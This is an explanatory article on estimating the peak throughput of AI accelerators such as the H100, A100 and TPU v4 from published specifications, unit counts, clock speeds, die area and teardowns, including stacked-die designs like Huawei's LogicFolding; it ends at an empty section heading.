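# Estimating the compute of AI accelerators from public hardware specifications

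## What a chip's throughput figure means and why it may have to be estimated

An AI accelerator is a chip, or a package of chips, built to do the matrix arithmetic of AI models quickly. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images. Others, such as Google's tensor processing units, were designed for machine learning. The usual measure of an accelerator is its throughput, the number of arithmetic operations it can complete per second. Companies use throughput to plan data centres, analysts add it up to estimate how much computing power a firm or country holds, and the United States uses it to help decide which chips need an export licence.

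Manufacturers publish throughput figures for many accelerators but not all, and these figures do not always measure the same thing. Where a figure is missing or doubtful, an analyst can estimate throughput from the chip's silicon area, transistor count, clock speed and power draw. Each of these narrows the range of possible throughputs but does not determine the exact value.

### The parts of an accelerator

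A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer, the thin disc on which a factory builds many copies of a circuit at once. A factory that makes chips designed by other companies is called a foundry, and the largest foundry company is TSMC, in Taiwan. The circuits are made of microscopic switches called transistors, and a large die holds tens of billions of them. NVIDIA's H100 is a GPU so common that analysts count other chips in multiples of it. Its die measures 814 square millimetres and has 80 billion transistors, according to NVIDIA (2022). The older A100 has a slightly larger die, at 826 square millimetres, but only 54.2 billion transistors.

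The H100 holds more transistors in less space than the A100 because TSMC makes it on a newer process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. The A100 uses a "7 nm" process, and the H100 uses one called 4N. Process names used to refer to a physical length on the chip, but they no longer do.

The size of a die is limited because the machines that project the circuit pattern onto the wafer cover only a limited area at a time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's dies approached that limit and how the company then moved to several dies per GPU with its Blackwell generation of 2024. The package, which is the housing for the die or dies, usually also holds high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the compute die. The H100 has five active stacks with 80 gigabytes in total. An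 analyst who measures silicon therefore has to add up all the compute dies in a package and leave out the memory stacks.

A chip does its arithmetic in multiply-accumulate (MAC) units, which multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum. By convention, this counts as two operations. Matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of such steps, so designers group MAC units into blocks that operate on whole small matrices. NVIDIA calls these blocks tensor cores and groups them, with other circuits, into streaming multiprocessors. Its first tensor cores, in 2017, multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third in one clock cycle. The product has 16 entries, each a sum of four products, so each tensor core performed 64 multiply-accumulates, or 128 operations, per cycle.

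A chip's throughput is the number of arithmetic operations it performs per second. For floating-point numbers, the form in which computers store numbers with a fractional part, the unit is floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). Accelerators reach hundreds or thousands of trillions of these, so makers use the teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s), which is one trillion FLOP/s. For whole-number arithmetic they use TOPS, trillions of operations per second. The published rate is nearly always peak throughput, which assumes that every enabled arithmetic unit works on every clock cycle, and real AI workloads fall short of it. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that NVIDIA calculates peak throughput at the boost clock, the chip's highest operating frequency.

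### One chip, several headline figures

The peak depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Fewer bits mean less precision, but also smaller circuits and less data to move. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the rate, though Del Sozzo and colleagues point to exceptions. NVIDIA's B300 runs about 3.1 times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, and on many GPUs going from 32 bits to 64 cuts the rate by a factor of 16 or more.

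A second doubling comes from sparsity. Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have been able to skip some multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighbouring values in a matrix are zero. NVIDIA counts the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them, and its white papers label the result "effective" throughput. Matrices without that pattern get no speedup, and the rate for them is called the dense rate.

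NVIDIA's H100 data sheet of February 2023 lists the tensor-core rates with sparsity, and the dense rates are half as high, according to a footnote. The table gives both rates for two versions of the H100 (the SXM module, for large servers, and the PCIe card, which fits standard servers) and for the A100, whose figures come from NVIDIA's H100 white paper. TF32 is the format tensor cores use for 32-bit work.

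| Peak tensor-core rate, TFLOP/s or TOPS | H100 SXM, dense | H100 SXM, sparse | H100 PCIe, dense | H100 PCIe, sparse | A100, dense | A100, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (TF32) | 495 | 989 | 378 | 756 | 156 | 312 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 1,979 | 756 | 1,513 | 312 | 624 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 3,958 | 1,513 | 3,026 | 624 | 1,248 |

An H100 figure of 1,979 could be the sparse 16-bit rate or the dense 8-bit rate, and 989 could be the dense 16-bit rate or the sparse TF32 rate. So even someone who knows the chip well can't tell which convention an unlabeled number in a news story or spreadsheet follows.

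The figure published under a single product name can also change. In a data sheet of July 2023, NVIDIA (2023) listed a third version, the H100 NVL, at 3,958 TFLOP/s for sparse 16-bit work, which according to a footnote covers two cards joined by a bridge. NVIDIA's present product page gives 1,671 TFLOP/s. Most of the drop comes from counting one card instead of two, but the rate per card also fell by about 16 per cent, from 1,979 TFLOP/s, between the preliminary specification and the later one. Launch figures for the other versions changed too. In the white paper, NVIDIA gave preliminary dense 16-bit rates of 1,000 TFLOP/s for the SXM version and 800 for the PCIe card, and the PCIe figure overstates that card's throughput by about 6 per cent.

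Vendors also publish headline throughput figures for whole servers. NVIDIA lists its eight-GPU H100 board at "over 32 petaFLOPS" (32,000 TFLOP/s) for sparse 8-bit operations. For dense 16-bit operations, the same board reaches about 7,900 TFLOP/s.

Mixing conventions distorts comparisons between chips more than it distorts any single figure. On dense 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 SXM is 3.2 times as fast as the A100. NVIDIA's white paper also advertises a sixfold gain, which compares the H100's 8-bit rate with the A100's 16-bit rate. Dividing the H100's largest figure by the A100's dense 16-bit rate would give a ratio of nearly thirteen. Del Sozzo and colleagues find the same fault in "Huang's law", a claim about the pace of GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive. It mixes precisions from 16 bits down to 4, and the resulting growth estimate is nearly double theirs.

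From here on, a throughput figure without a label is a peak rate for dense 16-bit arithmetic on the tensor cores or their equivalent. For the H100 SXM, that is 989 TFLOP/s. The chip's general-purpose cores have a much lower 16-bit rate (NVIDIA's preliminary figure was 120 TFLOP/s), which does not add to the tensor-core rate.

### Where specifications come from

The first sources to check are the maker's data sheet and white paper. A data sheet is a short list of figures for buyers and tends to omit details they don't need. The H100 data sheet of February 2023, for example, gives the transistor count and power rating but not the die area or clock speed. A white paper describes the design. NVIDIA's H100 white paper gives the die area, the number of multiprocessors and the number of tensor cores in each, but NVIDIA published it so early that it lists the clock speed as "Not Finalized". Rebuilding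 the throughput figure from its parts requires both kinds of document and a clock speed from another source.

Engineers also present their designs at conferences. At Hot Chips, a yearly meeting on new processors, NVIDIA's slides on the H100 gave the transistor count, the manufacturing process, the number of active multiprocessors and the size of the on-chip cache. Anyone who has a chip can also open the package and measure the die (a teardown).

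Several databases collect these figures. The one that AI researchers use most for counts of compute is Epoch AI's *Data on Machine Learning Hardware* (2024); Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The database covered just over 100 accelerators at its launch and now covers more than 180. A chip qualifies if someone has used it to train a notable AI model, or if it clearly belongs to machine learning by its description, number formats or family. Epoch AI defines each field and illustrates it with the 40-gigabyte A100. These are the fields that matter most for an estimate of throughput:

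| Field | Definition | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Die size | Area of the processing chip | 826 mm² |
| Number of transistors | Transistors in the processor | 54.2 billion |
| Process size | Nominal manufacturing scale | 7 nm |
| Base clock | Default operating frequency | 1,095 MHz |
| Boost clock | Maximum operating frequency | 1,410 MHz |
| Tensor cores | Number of NVIDIA's matrix units | 432 |
| Thermal design power | Maximum power the chip can give off as heat, in theory the most it can draw in sustained use | 400 W |
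| Tensor 16-bit performance | Rate for tensor operations at 16 bits | 310 TFLOP/s |
| ML OP/s | Highest rate in any format of 8 bits or more | 620 trillion per second |
| Total processing performance | Rate multiplied by bit width, for whichever format gives the highest product | 5,000 trillion bit-operations per second |

The A100's entries match NVIDIA's dense rates after rounding, so they don't include the speedup from sparsity. Precision needs more care because the A100's "ML OP/s" field holds the 8-bit rate, and a user who took it for a 16-bit rate would double their estimate of the chip's throughput. The last field follows a measure from the US export rules.

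Epoch AI fills in the fields from data sheets and says that columns "are often left empty" because the maker has not published the value or because it does not apply. Even the A100, one of the best documented accelerators, has blanks for 16-bit and 4-bit integer arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who collected data on 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, had the most difficulty with launch prices. They used NVIDIA's documents where possible and otherwise relied on two enthusiast databases, TechPowerUp and VideoCardz.

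Even a filled cell may contain an estimate. Where NVIDIA did not state how many multiply-accumulates a tensor core performs per cycle, Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated the number from the published throughput, the count of units and the clock frequency. This is reasonable for a study of trends, but a value calculated this way will always agree with the published throughput, so it cannot be used to check it.

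### When someone has to estimate

The simplest reason to estimate a chip's throughput is that its maker hasn't published a figure. A company that builds accelerators only for its own data centres has no buyers who need a data sheet, and a company under sanctions may prefer to hide what it can make. Firms that sell openly also often publish incomplete specifications. NVIDIA used to document each generation in great detail, but Del Sozzo and colleagues found that its public material on Blackwell concentrates on AI performance and leaves out much else. They had to derive figures for the single B100, B200 and B300 from the specifications of the multi-GPU boards that carry them.

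In other cases a figure exists, but there is reason to distrust it. A maker may have an incentive to overstate throughput to attract customers or investors, or to understate it to stay under an export threshold. Often the error is unintentional, because the maker quoted a sparse or 8-bit rate and others copied the number without its footnote. An estimate from the hardware can catch both deliberate and unintentional errors because it does not start from the maker's number.

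In the third case, people have to judge a chip without access to its design. A foundry knows the area of the die a customer has ordered and can estimate its transistor count, but the customer may not have disclosed the intended clock speed or what the circuits are for. An export official may have only a product description and a declared area. Both may have to decide whether the chip could exceed a legal limit before anyone has run a program on it.

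### Upper bounds, lower bounds and best guesses

A chip's physical specifications limit its throughput but are poor evidence of what that throughput is. The SXM and PCIe versions of the H100 have the same die area and the same 80 billion transistors, but the SXM version reaches 989 TFLOP/s and the PCIe version 756, because NVIDIA sells the PCIe card with fewer working multiprocessors and a lower power limit. The A100 has a larger die than either and reaches only 312 TFLOP/s. Even a die too defective to compute anything has the same area and transistor count as a working one.

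Such specifications can support an upper bound, which the true throughput does not exceed if certain premises hold. For example, a maker might claim 1,200 TFLOP/s for a new accelerator without mentioning precision or sparsity. Photographs show a single die of 600 square millimetres, and the foundry's process is no more advanced than the one used for the H100. The H100 SXM has a compute density (peak throughput divided by die area) of 989 / 814, or about 1.2 TFLOP/s per square millimetre. If the new chip's density is no higher, its peak throughput is at most about 730 TFLOP/s.

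The upper bound depends on the premise that the H100's compute density is the best the technology allows, so a cautious analyst states that premise next to the number. The H100 gives some of its area to 64-bit arithmetic, which AI models hardly use, and the SXM version runs with 132 of its 144 multiprocessors. With all 144 at the same clock speed, its compute density would be about 1.33, and the upper bound for the new chip would rise to roughly 795. A design without the 64-bit circuits might raise it further.

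Measured performance gives a lower bound on a chip's peak throughput. Multiplying two matrices of 8,192 rows and columns takes 8,192³ multiply-accumulates, or about 1.1 trillion operations, since each multiply-accumulate counts as two. If a tester times this at two milliseconds on the new accelerator, with dense 16-bit numbers, the chip has delivered 550 TFLOP/s. Its peak is at least that high and may be well above it, since the test program may have left many of the arithmetic units idle.

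The maker's claimed 1,200 TFLOP/s is far above even the more generous ceiling for a dense 16-bit rate. Half of it, 600, falls between the floor and the ceiling, so the maker most likely quoted a sparse or an 8-bit rate. If the maker had claimed 700, the ceiling would not have ruled out that figure, but it would not have confirmed it either.

A best guess gives the most probable value with an error range, for instance 620 TFLOP/s with a 90% chance that the true value lies between 560 and 700. To justify it, the analyst needs to know how much of their area similar chips devote to arithmetic, what clock speeds they run at, and how many of their units the makers disabled. The midpoint between a floor and a ceiling is not a best guess, because there is no reason to expect the true value to be near the middle. The true value should fall outside a 90% error range one time in ten.

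The choice among these estimates depends on the decision an analyst is informing. An official who asks whether a chip could cross a threshold needs the upper bound, and a tester who wants to show that a chip has crossed it needs the lower bound. A total over many kinds of chip should use the best guess for each, because a sum of upper bounds is correct only if every design reaches its upper bound.

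## Counting arithmetic units and multiplying by clock speed

The most direct way to estimate a chip's peak throughput is to count its arithmetic units. The formula is exact:

**peak throughput = 2 × MAC units enabled × multiply-accumulates started per unit per cycle × clock frequency**

The 2 follows from the convention that a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The third factor is the number of multiply-accumulates a unit starts per cycle. Each one takes several cycles to finish, but the unit can take in a new pair of numbers while it is still processing earlier pairs, so throughput depends on how often it can start an operation, not on how long each operation takes. Most units start one per cycle, but they may start more when the numbers are shorter. For example, the A100 has 6,912 general-purpose cores running at 1.41 GHz. NVIDIA (2020) gives their peak as 19.5 TFLOP/s for 32-bit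 numbers, 39 for bfloat16 (a 16-bit format with the range of a 32-bit one) and 78 for the standard 16-bit format. Each core must therefore start one, two or four multiply-accumulates per cycle, depending on the format.

Makers seldom publish the number of physical multipliers. They more often state how many multiply-accumulates a block performs per cycle, which is the product of the second and third factors. That product is enough to calculate throughput, because a block of 256 multipliers that each start one operation per cycle has the same throughput as a block of 128 that each start two.

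### Tensor cores and systolic arrays

The first tensor cores each performed 64 multiply-accumulates per cycle, and the A100's each perform 256, according to NVIDIA, which calls the operation a fused multiply-add. Each streaming multiprocessor in the A100 has four tensor cores, so it performs 1,024 multiply-accumulates per cycle.

NVIDIA states that each H100 multiprocessor has four tensor cores, as in the A100, and does twice as much matrix arithmetic per cycle. Each H100 tensor core must therefore perform 512 multiply-accumulates per cycle in 16-bit arithmetic, up from 256 in the A100.

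Google's TPUs use systolic arrays, which are rectangular grids of MAC units. In a common arrangement, each unit holds one entry of a matrix of model weights. Input numbers move one step across the grid per cycle, and running sums move one step down. Each unit multiplies the arriving input by its stored weight, adds the product to the arriving sum, and passes the input and the new sum along. Once data has filled the grid, every unit performs one multiply-accumulate per cycle, so the array's total per cycle is its width times its height. *Fast Inner-Product Algorithms and Architectures for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* (Pogue and Nicolici, 2023) also describes an array's size as width times height. The TPU v4 has two cores with four arrays each, and each array is 128 units wide and 128 high.

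| | A100 | H100 SXM | TPU v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor blocks | 108 | 132 | 2 |
| Matrix units per block | 4 tensor cores | 4 tensor cores | 4 systolic arrays |
| Multiply-accumulates per matrix unit per cycle | 256 | 512 | 16,384 |
| Multiply-accumulates per chip per cycle | 110,592 | 270,336 | 131,072 |
| Clock | 1.41 GHz | 1.83 GHz | 1.05 GHz |
| Calculated peak, TFLOP/s | 311.9 | 989.4 | 275.3 |
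| Published peak, TFLOP/s | 312 | 989 | 275 |

All three results match the published figures after rounding. The TPU v4 performs more multiply-accumulates per cycle than the A100 but has a lower peak because its clock is about a quarter slower. The table counts only the enabled multiprocessors on the two GPUs.

This agreement shows that the formula is right and that each maker's numbers are consistent with one another. It isn't independent evidence of speed, since the same company supplied both the inputs and the result. The formula is more useful when one of the numbers is missing. When NVIDIA announced the H100 in 2022, it had not settled the clock speed, but it said that higher frequencies contributed "approximately" a 1.3-fold gain over the A100. Multiplying the A100's 1.41 GHz by 1.3 gives 1.83 GHz and a peak of about 991 TFLOP/s, closer to the final 989 than NVIDIA's preliminary figure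 of 1,000. The match is partly luck, because a gain that rounds to 1.3 could put the peak anywhere from about 950 to 1,030.

### Base, boost and sustained clocks

A processor can run at many frequencies, and makers publish at most two or three of them. The base clock is the default frequency, which the maker expects the chip to hold under its specified power and cooling conditions. The boost clock is the highest frequency the chip reaches when power and temperature allow. The sustained clock is the average frequency over a long, heavy job. It depends on the program and the cooling, so data sheets don't list it.

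NVIDIA's headline figures use the boost clock. In its H100 white paper, NVIDIA notes that "peak clock" and "boost clock" mean the same thing for its data-centre GPUs. At the A100's base clock, which Epoch AI lists as 1,095 MHz, its peak would be 242 TFLOP/s, 22 per cent below the headline figure.

Two chips with the same rated peak throughput can also run at different speeds in practice. NVIDIA sold the 40-gigabyte A100 as a 400-watt module and as a 250-watt card, both rated at 312 TFLOP/s and with the same memory bandwidth. But NVIDIA put the card's performance on leading applications at 90 per cent of the module's. The most likely reason is that the card has less power available and so sustains a lower clock speed under load.

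Some chips have more than one boost clock. The H100 SXM has 16,896 general-purpose cores, and NVIDIA rates them at 67 TFLOP/s for 32-bit arithmetic, which requires about 1.98 GHz. The tensor cores' 989 TFLOP/s requires only 1.83 GHz. An analyst who found the higher frequency in a specification and applied it to the tensor cores would get 1,071 TFLOP/s, about 8 per cent too high.

The PCIe version of the H100 has the same problem, as a contributor to NVIDIA's developer forum found in *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*. The contributor divided published throughput by operations per cycle to recover the clock speed. The result matched the published boost clock for the A100 and its predecessor, the V100. For the H100 PCIe, the result was 1,620 MHz, but the board specification lists a maximum of 1,755 MHz. The two figures differ because the card's maximum for tensor-core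 work is 1,620 MHz, according to NVIDIA's white paper.

The backward calculation can also expose a mislabelled throughput figure. Suppose someone copies the H100 SXM's sparse 16-bit rate, 1,979 TFLOP/s, from the data sheet and labels it as the dense rate. Dividing by 540,672 operations per cycle gives a clock speed of 3.66 GHz, which is twice the real one and far above that of any comparable chip.

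### Why large accelerators have similar clocks

That check works because the clocks of large accelerators don't differ much. Among NVIDIA's flagship data-centre GPUs, the P100 (2016) had a boost clock of 1,480 MHz, the V100 (2017) 1,530 MHz and the A100 (2020) 1,410 MHz. The H100's tensor cores reach 1,830 MHz. Google's TPU v4 runs at 1,050 MHz and AMD's MI300X at up to 2,100 MHz. Throughput grew many times over in this period, mostly because of more and wider arithmetic units.

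Power is the main reason designers don't choose much higher clocks. A circuit's switching power is roughly proportional to its frequency and to the square of its voltage, and a higher frequency usually needs a higher voltage. If the voltage rises in proportion, a clock 20 per cent faster uses about 1.2³, or 1.73, times the power. Adding 20 per cent more units at the old clock gives the same throughput but uses only about 1.2 times the power, so a designer whose chip is near its cooling limit will usually prefer more units.

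Circuit design also limits clock speed, because a signal must get from one storage register to the next within a single cycle. Pogue and Nicolici built a MAC design whose longest path crossed two adders and a multiplier, instead of the usual one adder and one multiplier, and the extra adder lowered the maximum clock speed. Engineers can add registers to break up a long path, but the registers take up area and use power.

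Very low clocks are also unattractive, because halving the frequency means doubling the number of arithmetic units to keep the same throughput. The largest dies are already close to the maximum size that manufacturing equipment can print.

An analyst who knows the number and width of the units but not the clock speed can still make a useful estimate. If the clock lies between 1.05 and 2.1 GHz, a guess of 1.5 GHz gives a result at most 43 per cent too high or 29 per cent too low. For the H100 SXM, this guess gives 811 TFLOP/s, 18 per cent below the published figure. For the A100, it gives 332 TFLOP/s, which is 6 per cent too high. The error is largest for the TPU v4, whose clock is at the bottom of the range. Its estimate is 393 TFLOP/s, against a published 275.

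Knowing the maker narrows the range further. The four NVIDIA clocks above run from 1.41 to 1.83 GHz, and a guess of 1.6 GHz is within 14 per cent of all of them. But a new chip may fall outside the range of past designs. Clocks of other kinds of processor are also a poor guide. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*, some people had expected GPUs of the A100's generation to run at 2.0 or 2.5 GHz. At those clocks, the A100's units would have given 442 and 553 TFLOP/s, which is 42 and 77 per cent too high.

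### Finding the number and width of the units

When a chipmaker doesn't publish the unit count, programming documents may reveal it. A compiler, which translates programs into a chip's instructions, often needs data on how long each instruction occupies the hardware. If a compiler's timing table lists an instruction that multiplies a 32×8 matrix by an 8×32 matrix and occupies the matrix unit for 64 cycles, the instruction contains 8,192 multiply-accumulates, so the unit performs 128 per cycle. The calculation requires the cycle count as well as the matrix sizes because hardware can spread one instruction over many cycles. Advice to programmers can also hint at the unit count. For example, Google has recommended that TPU users make matrix dimensions multiples of 128, which is the side length of the TPU v4's arrays.

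Anyone who can run software on the chip can query its driver, the program the operating system uses to control it. NVIDIA's software returns the number of enabled multiprocessors and the maximum clock speed, but not the width of the tensor cores, which the analyst must find elsewhere. On a shared machine, the multiprocessor count may also be too low, because an operator can divide an A100 into as many as seven partitions, and a query from inside one counts only the multiprocessors assigned to it.

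Analysts can count units from photographs of the die without the maker's cooperation. A laboratory removes the package, then either strips away the metal wiring or images the silicon from the back, and looks for repeated blocks. Multiprocessors and large arrays are often recognisable because designers copy the same layout many times. Individual multipliers on a modern process are much harder to see, so an analyst may have to infer the width of a block from its area. Photographs also show units that the maker has switched off. The A100's die has 128 multiprocessors, but only 108 are enabled, so counting all of them would overstate throughput by 19 per cent.

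Timing tests can recover both the number of blocks and their width. To find the width, a tester repeats one matrix instruction thousands of times on a single block, with the data already in the block's registers so that memory doesn't slow it down. The tester then divides the number of multiply-accumulates by the number of cycles on the chip's internal counter, which gives the width in multiply-accumulates per cycle. Because the test counts cycles instead of seconds, the tester doesn't need to know the clock frequency. A result of 980 per block would suggest a width of 1,024, since designers usually choose powers of two and a test program loses a few cycles to overhead.

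To find the number of blocks, the tester runs increasing numbers of identical jobs, each large enough to occupy one block. On a chip with 108 blocks, 108 jobs finish together in one round, but 109 jobs need a second round and take about twice as long. A similar jump in running time reveals the side length of a systolic array. If the side is 128, a matrix with 129 columns takes about as long as one with 256, because the chip needs a second pass for the extra column.

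### What a wrong width does to the estimate

Errors in width are larger than errors in clock speed, because designers usually change widths by factors of two. The V100 has 640 tensor cores that each perform 64 multiply-accumulates per cycle. The A100 has only 432, but each is four times as wide, so its peak is 2.5 times as high. An analyst who assumed the width had not changed would have estimated 78 TFLOP/s for the A100, a quarter of the true figure. Assuming that the H100 kept the A100's width of 256 would have given 495 TFLOP/s, half the true figure.

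These wrong answers are easy to believe because they match other published numbers. NVIDIA lists 78 TFLOP/s as the 16-bit rate of the A100's general-purpose cores, and 495 TFLOP/s is the H100's dense TF32 rate. Overestimating the width can also produce a published number. A width of 1,024 for the H100's tensor cores would give 1,979 TFLOP/s, the chip's sparse 16-bit rate. A match with a published number therefore confirms an estimate only if the precision, sparsity convention and core type also match.

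If an estimate gets the side length of a square systolic array wrong by a factor of two, its throughput figure will be wrong by a factor of four. Google's first TPU had one array of 256×256 units. Assuming that array size for the TPU v4, whose arrays are 128×128, would give an estimate of 1,101 TFLOP/s instead of 275. Assuming 64×64 arrays would give 69 TFLOP/s.

The limited range of clocks helps to catch such errors. Consider again the fictional accelerator with a claimed 1,200 TFLOP/s, a measured rate of 550 and a ceiling, based on its die area, of about 795. Suppose a software query returns 96 processor blocks of unknown width. At clocks between 1.05 and 2.1 GHz, the possible peaks are:

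| Multiply-accumulates per block per cycle | Possible peak, TFLOP/s |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 206 to 413 |
| 2,048 | 413 to 826 |
| 4,096 | 826 to 1,652 |

The measured rate rules out a width of 1,024 and the ceiling rules out 4,096, which leaves 2,048. At that width, the claimed 1,200 TFLOP/s would need a clock of 3.05 GHz, while half that rate would need an ordinary 1.53 GHz. This supports the earlier conclusion that the maker quoted a sparse or 8-bit rate. This reasoning holds only if the width is a power of two. A width of 1,536 would allow peaks from 310 to 619 TFLOP/s, so the evidence would not exclude it.

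### When the count is right but the result is wrong

Even a correct count can give the wrong throughput if the chip uses a different method of multiplying matrices. Pogue and Nicolici built an accelerator around a shortcut that the mathematician Shmuel Winograd published in 1968. Ordinary matrix multiplication calculates a sum such as a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ with two multiplications. Winograd's method uses the identity

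a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The right-hand side has three multiplications, but a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on a column of the second. The chip can calculate each of these two products once and reuse it for many entries of the result, which leaves about one new multiplication for every two in the ordinary method. An array of this kind with the throughput of an ordinary 80×80 grid has 40 × 81 = 3,240 MAC units instead of 6,400. The formula would therefore give about half the throughput that makers would normally count for the array.

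Pogue and Nicolici's design is an exception for now. They write that nobody had previously implemented Winograd's method in a machine-learning accelerator. Their design also uses fixed-point numbers, for which adders need much less hardware than multipliers, so its savings don't necessarily carry over to floating-point arithmetic.

Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, can cause an error in the opposite direction. A maker can use it to limit the clock speed or to make the arithmetic units start operations less often. The silicon is unchanged, so an estimate based on a photograph or a unit count will be too high for the chip as sold. A timing test will measure the restricted rate, but only for the firmware installed at the time. In 2021 NVIDIA limited cryptocurrency mining speed on one of its gaming cards, the RTX 3060, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit.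 For a chip with such a cap, the unit count gives the throughput the hardware could reach if someone lifted the cap.

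## What die area and transistor count reveal

Analysts can often measure a chip's die area even when nobody can count its arithmetic units. Die area limits the number of transistors, which limits the amount of arithmetic hardware. Neither step is precise, since among five accelerators from the 7 nm generation, the number of transistors per square millimetre varies by a factor of about 2.3 and throughput per transistor varies by a factor of three.

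### Measuring a die without the maker's help

The cheapest way to measure die area is from a sharp photograph of the package, taken from directly above, that includes a part of known size. Makers publish the outer dimensions of many packages and circuit boards, and industry standards fix the sizes of many connectors. If a package 55 mm wide spans 1,100 pixels, each pixel covers 0.05 mm, and a die of 520 by 640 pixels measures 26 by 32 mm, or 832 square millimetres.

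Area is the product of two lengths, so a scale error that makes each length 2 per cent too long makes the area about 4 per cent too large. Common causes of measurement error are a tilted camera, a reference part that sits nearer the lens than the die, and resin that hides the die's edge. It can also be hard to tell what a piece of silicon does. The H100's package has room for six memory stacks, but only five are active, and some packages contain blank silicon that only adds stiffness.

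When a metal lid hides the die from photographs, analysts can use X-rays, which pass through the lid. Silicon absorbs so little of them, though, that the analyst may have to infer the die's outline from the solder bumps and copper around it. Computed tomography combines X-ray images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) used it to infer the size of the memory dies inside a phone processor's package. Their result was consistent with the storage density of the manufacturer's process, about 0.3 gibibits per square millimetre.

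A laboratory can remove a chip's lid and measure the bare die under a microscope, though this destroys the chip. Ahmad and Wagner, of the teardown laboratory at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, measured about 140 square millimetres for Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor, and about 29 for the Helio G99, a processor for cheaper phones. Analysts can also measure individual blocks, such as a processor core or a cache, from an image of the exposed circuits.

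Cross-sections show how small the transistors are and how many layers of silicon the package contains. A laboratory cuts through the die and examines the cut face with an electron microscope. Ahmad and Wagner studied the Kirin 9030 this way, as did the teardown company TechInsights in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*. Both attribute the chip to N+3, the most advanced process of the Chinese foundry SMIC. However, a few cuts sample only a tiny part of a die. One of Ahmad and Wagner's cuts seemed to show an unusual logic circuit, but analysis of the materials showed that they had cut into memory.

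### The lithography field limit

Most of the largest accelerator dies are nearly the same size because the lithography machine limits how large a die can be. The machine projects a pattern from a mask, also called a reticle, onto the wafer, and each exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. The A100's die has 96 per cent of that area and the H100's has 95 per cent.

If a measurement comes out well above the limit of 858 square millimetres for a single die, the analyst has almost certainly measured more than one. An area just below the limit is a poor guide to throughput. NVIDIA's V100, A100 and H100 all have dies between 814 and 826 square millimetres, but their peak throughputs are 125, 312 and 989 TFLOP/s.

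Cerebras, an American chip company, is the main exception to this limit. It connects neighbouring fields with wires so that most of a wafer becomes a single processor, and its WSE-3 measures 46,225 square millimetres. The limit may become tighter for other companies because the newest lithography machines, known as high-NA, print finer patterns but expose a field only half as large.

### Two dies in one package

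NVIDIA got past the limit with the B200 and B300, two Blackwell-generation accelerators. Each package holds two dies that NVIDIA describes as "reticle-limited". A 10-terabyte-per-second link joins them, and software treats the pair as one GPU. The two dies have 208 billion transistors in total.

NVIDIA's description implies a large die but doesn't give its exact area. The field limit caps the two dies in each of these GPUs at 1,716 square millimetres in total, so each GPU must average at least 121 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 98 million for the H100.

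The B200's peak is 2,250 TFLOP/s, or at least 1.3 TFLOP/s per square millimetre across its two dies. An analyst who divided the package's throughput by the area of one die would get 2.6 or more and might conclude that NVIDIA had made a much larger advance. Conversely, a trade report may give the throughput or transistor count of a single die without saying so, and dividing that by the package's area would understate the density. The analyst has to check that both numbers refer to the same amount of silicon before dividing them.

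### Stacked logic

A second die is harder to notice when it lies underneath the first. In May 2026 Huawei announced a design of this kind called LogicFolding. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei claims sanctions-busting breakthrough with 1.4nm-class chips by 2031* (2026), Huawei said two layers of logic would raise transistor density by 55 per cent without the most advanced lithography machines, which China can't buy. The company plans to extend the design to its Ascend AI accelerators by 2030.

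The first chip on sale with this design is the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor. Huawei claims that transistor density rose from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). The semiconductor analyst Kurnal has since published photographs of the silicon that show two stacked dies, each 11.13 by 10.84 mm, according to *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Each die covers about 121 square millimetres, so an analyst who measured the chip only from above would miss half of its 241 square millimetres of silicon.

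The claimed density also depends on which area Huawei divides by. Ahmad and Wagner point out that the company counts the transistors in all the layers but divides by the area of the footprint alone. Using the area of both dies halves the density from 238 million to 119 million, which is less than the 155 million Huawei gives for the earlier, unstacked chip. Ahmad and Wagner also applied Huawei's method to AMD's MI450X, which also stacks dies, and got a theoretical density of 460 million.

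TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports Huawei's claim that the "core die area" fell to 62.5 per cent of the previous generation's. That is difficult to reconcile with the photographs, in which the chip's footprint is about 86 per cent of the 140 square millimetres that Ahmad and Wagner measured for the Kirin 9030. The total silicon area is 1.7 times the Kirin 9030's. Huawei's percentage may refer to only part of the chip.

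Much of the second layer does no arithmetic. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes how the video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open. In the largest processor core, most of the units that carry out instructions are on the upper die, above the caches. Vertical connections for power and signals take up about 8 per cent of the lower die's usable area. The rest of that die holds mostly cache and input-output circuits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*.

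Moving the caches underneath frees space on the upper die for more arithmetic units. Tom's Hardware reports Huawei's claim that the chip's AI unit maintains 29 TOPS at a frequency 63 per cent lower, which would require about 2.7 times as many operations per cycle. Assuming that throughput per cycle grows in proportion to total silicon would underestimate that increase, because total silicon grew only 1.7 times.

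### From area to transistor count

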